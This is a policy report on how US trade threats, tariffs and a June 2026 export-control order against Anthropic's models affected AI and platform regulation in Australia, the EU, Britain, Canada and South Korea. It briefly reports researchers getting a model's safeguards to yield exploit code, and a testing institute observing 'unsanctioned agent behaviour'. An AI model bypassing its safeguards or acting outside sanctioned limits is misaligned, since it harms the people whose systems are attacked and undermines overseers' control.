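The government has been just as firm about keeping children under 16 off social media. B&T's *Albanese Defends News Bargaining Code & Social Media Ban* reports that in April 2025, when the American tariffs arrived, Albanese said he had "no intention of repealing" the ban. He has since gone further, and by August 2026 a Senate committee was examining a bill to raise the penalties for breaking the ban and give eSafety more power to demand information. The consumer advocate Carol Bennett supported the bill in her evidence to the committee (Bennett (2026), in *Opening Statement*).

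The news bargaining incentive is better evidence of American influence. It is a levy on large social media and search companies that do not pay Australian publishers for news. The government announced it in December 2024, and by March 2025 American industry groups were asking the Trump administration to act against it. One of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, called it a "coercive and discriminatory tax", according to IBTimes Australia's *Australia Faces US Trade Backlash As Tech Giants Push Trump For Retaliation*. The US Trade Representative then listed it as a concern in a report on trade barriers. B&T reported that the Australian government had by then paused the policy to avoid worsening tensions with Washington.

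If B&T was right about the motive, this was an example of anticipation. But the government later revived the policy. In May 2026 the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business lobby, objected to a new draft and reminded Canberra of the US government's long-standing opposition to digital services taxes (NFTC (2026)). Meta called the scheme "grossly unfair", according to ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News*. Parliament still passed it on 20 August 2026.

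The law sets the levy at 2.5% of a company's Australian digital advertising revenue and makes paying publishers cheaper than paying the levy. According to *Australia Passes Law to Levy Tech Giants as Nigerian Media Awaits FG* (Addeh, 2026), each dollar a company spends on a deal with a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of levy, and each dollar spent with a smaller one cancels A$2. A company with A$1 billion in advertising revenue would owe A$25 million, but it could cancel the whole amount with about A$16.7 million in deals with large publishers. It would need deals with at least eight publishers, and the law caps how much any single deal can count.

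This design was a response to Meta more than to Trump. Under a 2021 law, a platform could avoid paying by removing news from its service, and the government said the levy closed that loophole (Hamit 2026, *Australia passes law pushing digital platforms to pay news publishers*). The design may also let ministers describe the levy as an incentive to negotiate, though American critics still call it a tax.

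| Policy | American objections | What Australia did |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory AI guardrails | None to the guardrails themselves, in Husic's or Middleton's account | Dropped them in December 2025 |
| Under-16s social media ban | Heat from Trump and Musk over social media laws, in Husic's account | Kept the ban and proposed higher penalties |
| News bargaining incentive | Trade Representative's report and industry lobbying | Paused it in early 2025, passed it in August 2026 |
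| Digital Duty of Care | White House, Embassy and ambassador | Passed it with much higher fines |

Of these four policies, the government dropped only the guardrails, the one policy that these accounts don show any American official opposing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that open threats drive Australian policy. The government may have dropped the guardrails because it anticipated American objections, but the pattern would also fit if they had less support within the government than the other three policies did.

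The news levy suggests that American pressure can delay Australian legislation without preventing it. About 18 months passed between the reported pause and the new law. That delay would not matter much to publishers in the long run, but frontier AI may change a great deal in 18 months, and a delayed safety law could come too late to regulate the models it was meant for.

### How much this says about frontier AI

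The Digital Duty of Care shows that Australia can pass a law the United States openly opposes, but frontier AI might be different in several ways.

Online safety laws are unusually easy for politicians to support. Parliament passed the under-16s ban with what Albanese called overwhelming support, and few politicians want to defend a platform against worried parents. Frontier AI rules protect people from less familiar dangers, such as a model breaking into a computer system. Still, the surveys that circulated in Canberra suggest that Australians want limits on AI too, and the OpenAI intrusion gave them a concrete example of the danger. The gap in public support between online safety laws and AI rules is probably smaller than it was in 2024.

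The duty also applies to services that Australians use, including chatbots, and does not govern how a company develops a model. The American objections were mainly about speech, and these would largely not apply to a rule on incident reports or independent evaluation. The complaint about burdens on American companies would be stronger, since the affected developers are mostly American. Brat's post of 24 November concerned the Digital Duty of Care, even though Australia had announced its frontier rules two weeks earlier. He may have had no objection to those rules, or may have been waiting for a bill.

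The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, calls the law authoritarian and has promised to repeal it if his Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. His party shares some of the American concerns, so the United States could get most of what it wants by waiting for the election. Platforms that expect repeal may also wait, meeting only the law's cheapest requirements until then, especially since DIGI, an industry group that represents several of them, already says the law is too vague to follow.

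Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. Desai's warning was about fines, and no American company has yet had to pay one under the new act. Washington will have far more reason to retaliate if eSafety seeks billions of dollars from a company like Meta than it had when parliament passed the act.

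## How other governments have fared under American pressure

The European Union, unlike Australia, has already fined several American technology companies under its newer digital laws. On 24 July 2026 Trump wrote that the EU would "pay a very big price" for the fines, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. The EU, Britain, Canada and South Korea have all planned technology rules that American officials disliked, and some have since delayed or dropped them. American pressure explains some of these decisions much better than others.

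### Tariffs after the Supreme Court ruling

Tariffs are the penalty allies have most reason to expect, and they became slower to impose in 2026. After returning to office, Trump put tariffs on nearly every trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which let him announce a rate and collect it within days. The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down in February 2026 in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The administration replaced them with a 10% levy for a few months, then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974.

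Section 301 requires a procedure, which Mondaq's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity In Manufacturing Sectors* explains:

1. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opens an investigation, either on its own initiative or because an interested person has petitioned for one.
2. It takes public comments and holds hearings. Within about 12 months, it decides whether a foreign government's conduct is "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and burdens or restricts American commerce.
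3. If so, it can impose duties, suspend trade concessions or negotiate a binding agreement. It normally has 30 days to act, though it can wait up to 180 more.
4. The action ends after four years unless the American industry that benefits asks to continue it.

Under Section 301 of its Trade Act, the United States can deem a foreign law "unreasonable" even if it breaks no trade agreement, and can penalize industries outside the dispute. In *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), the trade consultant Yan Guangpu points out that European exporters with nothing to do with technology could face tariffs because of the EU's rules on American platforms.

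France has kept its digital services tax, which takes 3% of large technology companies' revenue in France, despite repeated American tariff threats. In 2019 the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that the tax discriminated against American companies. USTR later announced 25% duties on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, but suspended them before collecting any. In June 2026 Trump was still demanding that France remove the tax, and threatened 100% tariffs on French wine.

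The new procedure gives allies more warning than the emergency law did. USTR opened investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies on 11 March 2026. On 25 November USTR (2026) found against 14 of them, and it will not hold hearings on the proposed tariffs until late January 2027. But this process also makes the tariffs harder to challenge, so they could last for years. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* describes them as legally more durable than the emergency tariffs, and quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's prediction in dissent that the ruling "might not substantially constrain" a president's power to order tariffs.

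The November findings cover the EU and South Korea but not Britain, Canada or Australia, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026). They concern factory capacity, not digital rules. Since July, 60 trading partners have also faced Section 301 tariffs of 10% to 12.5% because, the White House says, they failed to crack down on forced labour. These general tariffs may weaken American leverage over AI, since a government has no reason to drop a safety law to avoid a tariff it will face anyway.

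### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two sets of duties that are easy to confuse. One covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, and applies to many European companies as well as American ones. The other covers general-purpose models. The strictest duties in this second set apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

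Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of US$200 billion, the maximum fine is US$6 billion.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems but left the fines for general-purpose models on schedule. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026).

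The Omnibus also tightened parts of the Act. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

Late standards best explain the delay. Companies were supposed to show that they met the high-risk duties by following technical standards, but the European bodies writing them were late. As FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes, the Commission's November 2025 proposal therefore tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law kept those dates but dropped the link to standards. The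 late standards explain why these particular duties had to be postponed, but not why companies should keep the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

European companies had wanted that certainty. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time that August. In November it proposed delaying only the high-risk duties, by up to 16 months.

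The wish to relieve European business also predated Trump's second term. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which the Commission published in September 2024, criticised the burden of EU technology law. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the amendment is meant to reduce that burden and fix acknowledged problems with implementation, aims that correspond fairly closely to the industrial and technical explanations.

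American pressure explains the Omnibus less well, because American officials had objected most specifically to the duties on general-purpose models. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for those models. The Commission published the code in July anyway, and most of the large American developers signed it, though Meta refused. That August the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase that could cover almost anything. If the Omnibus had mainly been a concession to Washington, we would expect it to relieve the developers of frontier models, but it mostly relieved banks, employers and manufacturers.

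The United States may still have had a small influence. American software companies also sell high-risk systems in Europe, and governments negotiating over tariffs could present a delay they already wanted as a favour to Trump. Establishing this would require accounts from inside the negotiations. Trump's threat of 24 July cannot have contributed to the delay, because EU governments had given the Omnibus their final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

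Not every European government has become more lenient. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that on 30 September 2026 an Italian decree introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI.

Trump's threat concerned a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant platforms. On 21 July American lawmakers asked for a Section 301 investigation of that law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days later the Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers. The next day Trump announced an investigation, said the fines would be "entirely reversed" and promised a substantial tariff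 "at the earliest possible moment".

It is unclear whether USTR has formally opened a Section 301 investigation over the fines, and a social media post does not open one. USTR's November proposal on overcapacity set the EU's main tariff rate at up to 15%. This was the ceiling the EU and the United States had agreed at Turnberry in July 2025, and the Commission expects the United States to respect it (Frankl, 2026, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*). So four months after the Google fine, the proposed rate included no obvious surcharge for it.

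National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that the EU's rate could rise to 20% if USTR judged consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. An extra five percentage points on only 18 billion euros of goods would come to 900 million euros, slightly more than the Google fine. American importers would pay the duty, but European exporters would lose sales. The United States could therefore easily make a fine of this size a poor bargain for Europe, if it were willing to reopen the Turnberry agreement and raise prices for its own importers.

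The fine is modest evidence against Leicht's prediction that the EU would not enforce its frontier AI rules once they became expensive for an American developer. Trump had repeatedly warned the Commission, and it fined Google anyway. But the Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and Google's parent company takes in about $400 billion a year, so the fine was roughly a fortieth of the maximum. Officials may have considered the offence minor or chosen a figure they thought Washington would tolerate. A developer that broke the AI Act could reasonably expect similar restraint.

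### The United Kingdom

Britain provides the best evidence that a government delayed AI regulation because it feared an American reaction. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised a law regulating the developers of the most powerful models. Its bill would have required companies to submit large language models to the British AI safety institute for testing, and was due before Christmas 2024, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Three Labour sources then said ministers had postponed the bill to at least the summer of 2025, were reconsidering it in light of Trump's opposition to regulation, and did not want to discourage American investment.

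TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that the sources told The Guardian the delay was an attempt to please the Trump administration. Husic, a former minister, gave his account of Australia on the record, but more than a year after the guardrails stalled. The British sources were anonymous and may have had grievances of their own, but they were describing a decision the government had just made. Their account also fits the timing, because Britain wanted a binding law while Biden was president and put it off once Trump had returned.

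This doesn't explain why there was still no bill almost two years later. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* reports that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted to replace the narrow bill with a comprehensive one that would also cover copyright, after artists objected to the government's plans. Britain then changed prime minister, and by October 2026 Andy Burnham's government could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Fear of Trump may have caused the first delay, but copyright and indecision did more to prolong it.

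Britain has twice declined to sign an international declaration that the United States also declined. The first was at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation". The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. This objection was believable because Britain had founded the summit series at Bletchley Park in 2023 with a meeting about the dangers of advanced AI, and the Paris declaration was mostly about other things.

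That objection did not apply to the statement that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, which called for testing before release and independent evaluation. Britain had promoted both for three years but did not join. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Burnham's team wanted more cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements now could alienate the White House, according to mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026). The evidence is again one anonymous source, but it is hard to think of another good reason for Britain to reject a text so close to its own policy.

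Britain's caution did not exempt it from American efforts to control access to new models. In the same week, news emerged that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's testing institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration wanted to be sure the models were secure before partners received them, so the request was probably not a punishment for anything Britain had done.

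The UK and the US signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding promise to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. By December American officials had paused it because of disagreements over other trade barriers, including British food standards. Britain had postponed its AI bill to protect the technology relationship, but it could still lose the benefits over an unrelated trade dispute.

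In October 2026 Britain moved cautiously towards binding rules. On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects hospitals, utilities and other essential services, to address risks from AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). On 19 October it tabled a new clause, leaving the details to secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports.

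Commentators disagree about how much the clause would do. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. Miller, who sells AI monitoring, argues in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that it is too weak. Miller says the clause lets the government gather information after an incident involving a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves companies to decide whether to report near misses. When an MP asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. If the minister is unsure what it covers, American officials probably are too, and that may help Britain.

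Smith also worries that Britain could lose access to models even if Washington never retaliates, because developers may release them later in countries with more rules. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the 7%. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how the AI Act might affect releases, though other European laws, such as those on data protection and competition, could account for some of it.

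British MPs want much more than the October clause. In November the House of Commons committee on business and science called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and stop a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Burnham has put more effort into diplomacy. He hopes leaders will agree on an AI "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr, citing Politico. This will need American consent, so he is expected to begin with private talks and avoid any major move when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump. A national bill would not need Trump's consent, but introducing one during those talks would be awkward.

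### Canada

Canada gave in to an open American threat over its digital services tax. The tax was 3% of the revenue above C$20 million a year that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, and it applied retroactively from 2022. A company with C$1 billion a year in such revenue would have owed about C$88 million on 30 June 2025, when the first payment, covering three years, fell due. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and promised new tariffs. Two days later Canada announced that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed.

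The American threat is enough to explain Canada's retreat. The government had defended the tax for years, but backed down within 48 hours of the United States threatening Canada specifically over it. The finance department presented the decision as a way to restart the negotiations.

Dropping the tax removed one American grievance, but Trump found others, and Canada got little in return. On 1 August he raised the emergency tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. In October he broke off the talks again because the province of Ontario had run a television advertisement that quoted Ronald Reagan criticising tariffs. The two countries were still negotiating in July 2026.

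Canada's main AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. It died in January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, when Justin Trudeau, then the prime minister, suspended parliament. He was resigning after a revolt in his own party. American pressure played no part in the bill's failure, though someone who compared only Canadian law before and after Trump's return might conclude that it did.

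The Canadian government has since proposed online harms and privacy laws that could bring large fines for AI companies, including American ones. At a US Embassy briefing for reporters on AI policy in Ottawa in July 2026, an official said that AI companies were "best suited" to identify and respond to consumers' needs, and that "pro-innovation regulation does not mean no regulation". The official would not comment on the bills or say whether AI partnerships were part of the wider trade negotiations, Global News reported.

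This is much milder than what American diplomats told Australia about its Digital Duty of Care two months later. Timing may explain the difference, since Australia had published a draft and was about to pass it. The embassy may also have seen no need to spell out the risk to a government that had abandoned a tax in two days.

The official was more direct about Canada's efforts to develop its own AI. Washington did not object to Canadian companies selling what they did best, but the official thought it made no sense for Canada to build every part of an AI system itself, which would be slow and expensive. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has said much the same in friendlier terms, telling a summit in Toronto that "sovereignty is not solitude".

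### South Korea

South Korea has a general AI law in force, but its penalties are very low. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI and manage the risks of systems used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. Developers of the largest models have additional safety duties, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

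Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000. For the developer with revenue of US$200 billion, the EU's limit is about 300,000 times higher. The Korean government has also said it will not impose fines for at least the first year, so companies that break the law before early 2027 can expect guidance instead of a fine.

The dates suggest that South Korea's AI law is lenient for reasons other than fear of the United States. The National Assembly set the maximum fine while Biden was president, so it cannot have been a concession in talks with Trump. The government did plan the grace period in 2025, during trade negotiations, but Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready. Unlike Australia, South Korea also has its own AI developers to protect, and heavy fines would have hurt them too.

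American pressure is easier to find in Korean policy on online platforms. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The fact sheet specifically mentions the regulation of online platforms and the fees that network operators want to charge companies that send them a lot of traffic. Korean lawmakers had already slowed a platform bill during the trade talks. The fact sheet does not mention the AI Basic Act, though an American official could argue that the Act counts as a digital law.

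The force of a clause like this depends on the penalty for breaking it. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025) observed that many of the understandings Trump reached in Asia that autumn were non-binding. The November 2026 tariff proposals could create a penalty for South Korea. Its proposed rate is up to 15%, the same as the EU's, but could rise to 25% if USTR finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The investigation concerns excess factory capacity, so USTR would have to extend it beyond that subject to punish a digital law. Korean exporters of cars and electronics would still prefer to avoid the risk.

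### Taxes, content and AI safety

In these four cases, the United States has tied tariffs to taxes on technology companies and to fines on their platforms, but not to an AI safety rule. Trump broke off talks with Canada over a tax. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that in June 2026 he threatened 100% tariffs on EU countries planning new digital services taxes. His July threat was about fines under competition rules, and the Korean promise covers platforms and network fees. American officials have opposed AI safety rules through letters, speeches and appeals at international meetings.

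Washington has not necessarily decided to tolerate such rules. Taxes and platform fines have cost American companies billions of dollars, whereas the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models became available only in August 2026, Korea has promised not to fine anyone yet, and Britain has no frontier law to enforce. American officials have therefore had no penalty under these rules to retaliate against. If the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic as it fined Google, Trump would have almost the same complaint.

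The most serious American interference with AI safety work in these cases came when the administration kept new models from British testers by asking two American companies to withhold them. The request did not involve trade law, and it required no investigation, public hearing or finding that Britain had behaved unreasonably. The administration could make the same request about testers in Canberra.

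| Government | What it planned | What Washington did | What changed | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Opposed the code for general-purpose models; threatened tariffs over platform fines | High-risk duties moved to December 2027 and August 2028; fines for general-purpose models began on time | Late standards and pressure from European companies |
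| United Kingdom | A bill requiring tests of powerful models | Criticised regulation in general; asked developers to withhold models from British testers until a US review | No frontier AI bill; stayed out of two declarations; added a narrower clause to a cyber bill | Copyright dispute, change of prime minister and disagreement among ministers |
| Canada | A digital services tax; later, online harms and privacy bills | Broke off trade talks over the tax; declined to comment on the bills | Dropped the tax in two days; kept the bills | Very little for the tax |
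| South Korea | A general AI law with small fines; a platform bill | Obtained a promise on digital laws in trade talks | AI law took effect with a grace period for fines; platform bill slowed | For the AI law, its own developers' interests and a fine set before Trump took office |

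## American control over models, chips and data centres

An export-control order on an AI model can take effect the same evening and cut off people who are already using the model, whereas a Section 301 tariff takes months of hearings. The US Commerce Department issued such an order in June 2026, the first known one against a particular frontier model according to National Law Review (2026). It lasted 18 days and was unrelated to any ally's AI law, but it shows fairly well how a cut-off would work.

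### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

Three days later, at 5:21pm on a Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). In the letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic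 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that every model the company tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing a complaint against itself, so this is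 not independent evidence, but outsiders can check the claim about Kimi K2.7 because its weights are public.

Neither side's account mentions anything an ally had done. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* suggested that the American government had used export controls as a convenient way to target Anthropic, which it had been fighting for months, and that foreigners may have lost access only as a side effect. If so, an ally could not have avoided the cut-off by being more cooperative on regulation.

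### How using a model became an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules on what American companies may send abroad. It can confidentially inform a single company that a particular transaction needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to.

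The letter covered both sending the models abroad and "deemed exports" inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, giving controlled source code to an Australian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to Australia. Anthropic therefore had to keep its own foreign employees away from its newest models.

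Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Neither required the US government to treat Australia like Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign person and exempted no country, including members of the Five Eyes. The lack of exemptions may have been due to haste, though a source told CNN that officials had earlier floated banning foreigners from working on such models, an idea that never reached a draft of the June executive order (Gold, in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*).

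The legal argument was weak in places. Commerce had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remained on its website, that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. Fable 5's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this stretches the rules too far, since they do not treat finished software as a deemed export merely because an engineer might work out the source code from it.

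A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The US government's weak legal case should give allies little comfort. A court would probably have needed longer than 18 days to decide, and the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group, expects that the government would change the regulations if it lost.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, now allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it too. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the organisations on the list were American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

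Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help its testers, and substantial computing power. Allies had also lost access to the models but had no part in this bargain.

They regained access to Mythos 5 more slowly. When the order ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government on extending access to international partners. The EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, began testing the model only in September.

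### Did allies lose Mythos in April or June?

Anthropic restricted the model in April, and the US government did so in June. Some accounts have treated these two restrictions as one. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, compiled from other outlets' reports, describes the model's release in April and then says a Trump administration edict "initially" barred Australian agencies and was partly wound back after a couple of months.

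| Date in 2026 | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | It announced Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and gave it to a small and mostly American group |
| Early June | Anthropic | It extended Mythos Preview to 150 organisations worldwide, including some in Australia |
| 12 June | US government | It barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 26 June | US government | It allowed Mythos 5 to return to listed American organisations |
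| 30 June | US government | It withdrew the order |
| 1 September | Anthropic | It released Mythos 5.1, reportedly without giving it to British testers first |

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber-security agency, gives the April date. Anthropic's restriction was not then aimed at foreigners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even CISA, America's civilian cyber-defence agency, had no access two weeks after the announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model that month. Australia had signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April but received only briefings for the first two months.

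### What Australia, Canada and Britain lost

Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic's most advanced AI* reports that Australian security agencies and defenders of critical infrastructure lost access about two weeks after getting it. The effect is hard to judge. They had received Mythos Preview, an older model that the June letter did not name, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Some organisations may therefore have kept Mythos Preview throughout, and many more may never have started using it. When Capital Brief contacted nearly 40 Australian companies and agencies in early June for *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos*, none would confirm having it.

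Canada's government also gained access that month and then lost it (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). No report describes an attack that succeeded in either country because the models were unavailable. Defenders had barely begun using the tool, so an 18-day interruption would not be expected to cause one. A cut-off two years from now, with the model built into daily work, could be much worse.

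Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, but then lost access to the released model under the order. It was later able to study Mythos 5, and reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour". TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, though comparable American organisations got the model.

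No export order was in force by then. Anthropic has given no reason for its decision, though the administration's request that companies withhold new models from British testers may explain it. The same month, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so not every American company had shut it out. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think-tank, called any British strategy that relies on the testers beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too confident after one withheld model. Still, the institute has no right of access to any model, and the June order showed that helping to test a model does not guarantee access to it afterwards.

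### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November, the day after his speech to APEC leaders, Trump told reporters that American companies could build data centres in other countries, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". He added that he had not yet told his officials, as The Korea Times' *Trump vows 'tremendous tax' for US firms building data centers* (2026) reports. He justified the tax by saying that China would take the data centres if America let them go abroad, and that he wanted American towns to welcome them and make the developers pay. Local opposition to data centres had just hurt Republicans in the midterm elections.

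Australia could lose a lot of this investment. Microsoft and Amazon have announced plans worth $25 billion and $20 billion, apparently in Australian dollars, according to HeadTopics' *Trump Vows Tremendous Tax on US Firms Building Data Centers Abroad*. Anthropic is the proposed main tenant of a data centre in Queensland's Western Downs and is considering Australia as a second location for training its models. Trump did not say whether his tax would apply to a company that only leases space. The Queensland project has a more immediate problem, with 595 public submissions opposing it or asking for a delay.

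Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, replied two days later that American companies had good reason to build backup capacity abroad, because keeping all their capacity in one country would leave it vulnerable. He said Australia still wanted the investment and would keep working with Washington. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, answered in Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* that Australia was also vulnerable because it relied on a few overseas suppliers and had no backup of its own. He said Australia did not have sovereignty if one press conference could cast doubt on its AI plans.

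The tax has no legal text, and when journalists asked for details, the White House referred them back to Trump's remarks. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) explains why he would probably need Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, Trump named no law that delegates that power to him for this purpose, and a data centre in Finland is not an import he could put a tariff on. From January he will face Democratic majorities in Congress, and many of those Democrats promised to restrain data centres. They have little obvious reason to pass a tax that would push more data centres into American towns.

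A tax that is unlikely to pass can still discourage companies from building data centres in Australia. Suppose a company would save A$500 million by building a A$10 billion data centre in Australia instead of Texas, but the tax would be 20% of the cost. If the company sees a 10% chance of the tax, the expected charge is A$200 million and it should still choose Australia. At 30%, the expected charge is A$600 million and it should choose Texas. The company might also wait, and Australia would then lose some investment even if Congress never voted on the tax.

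Trump made his threat ten days after Australia announced its frontier rules, but he didn't connect the two in his reported remarks. He singled out Finland, where Google is investing €13 billion. Finland's president had helped launch the September statement calling for control of frontier AI, but Trump didn't mention that either.

### The Quad initiative and controls on chips

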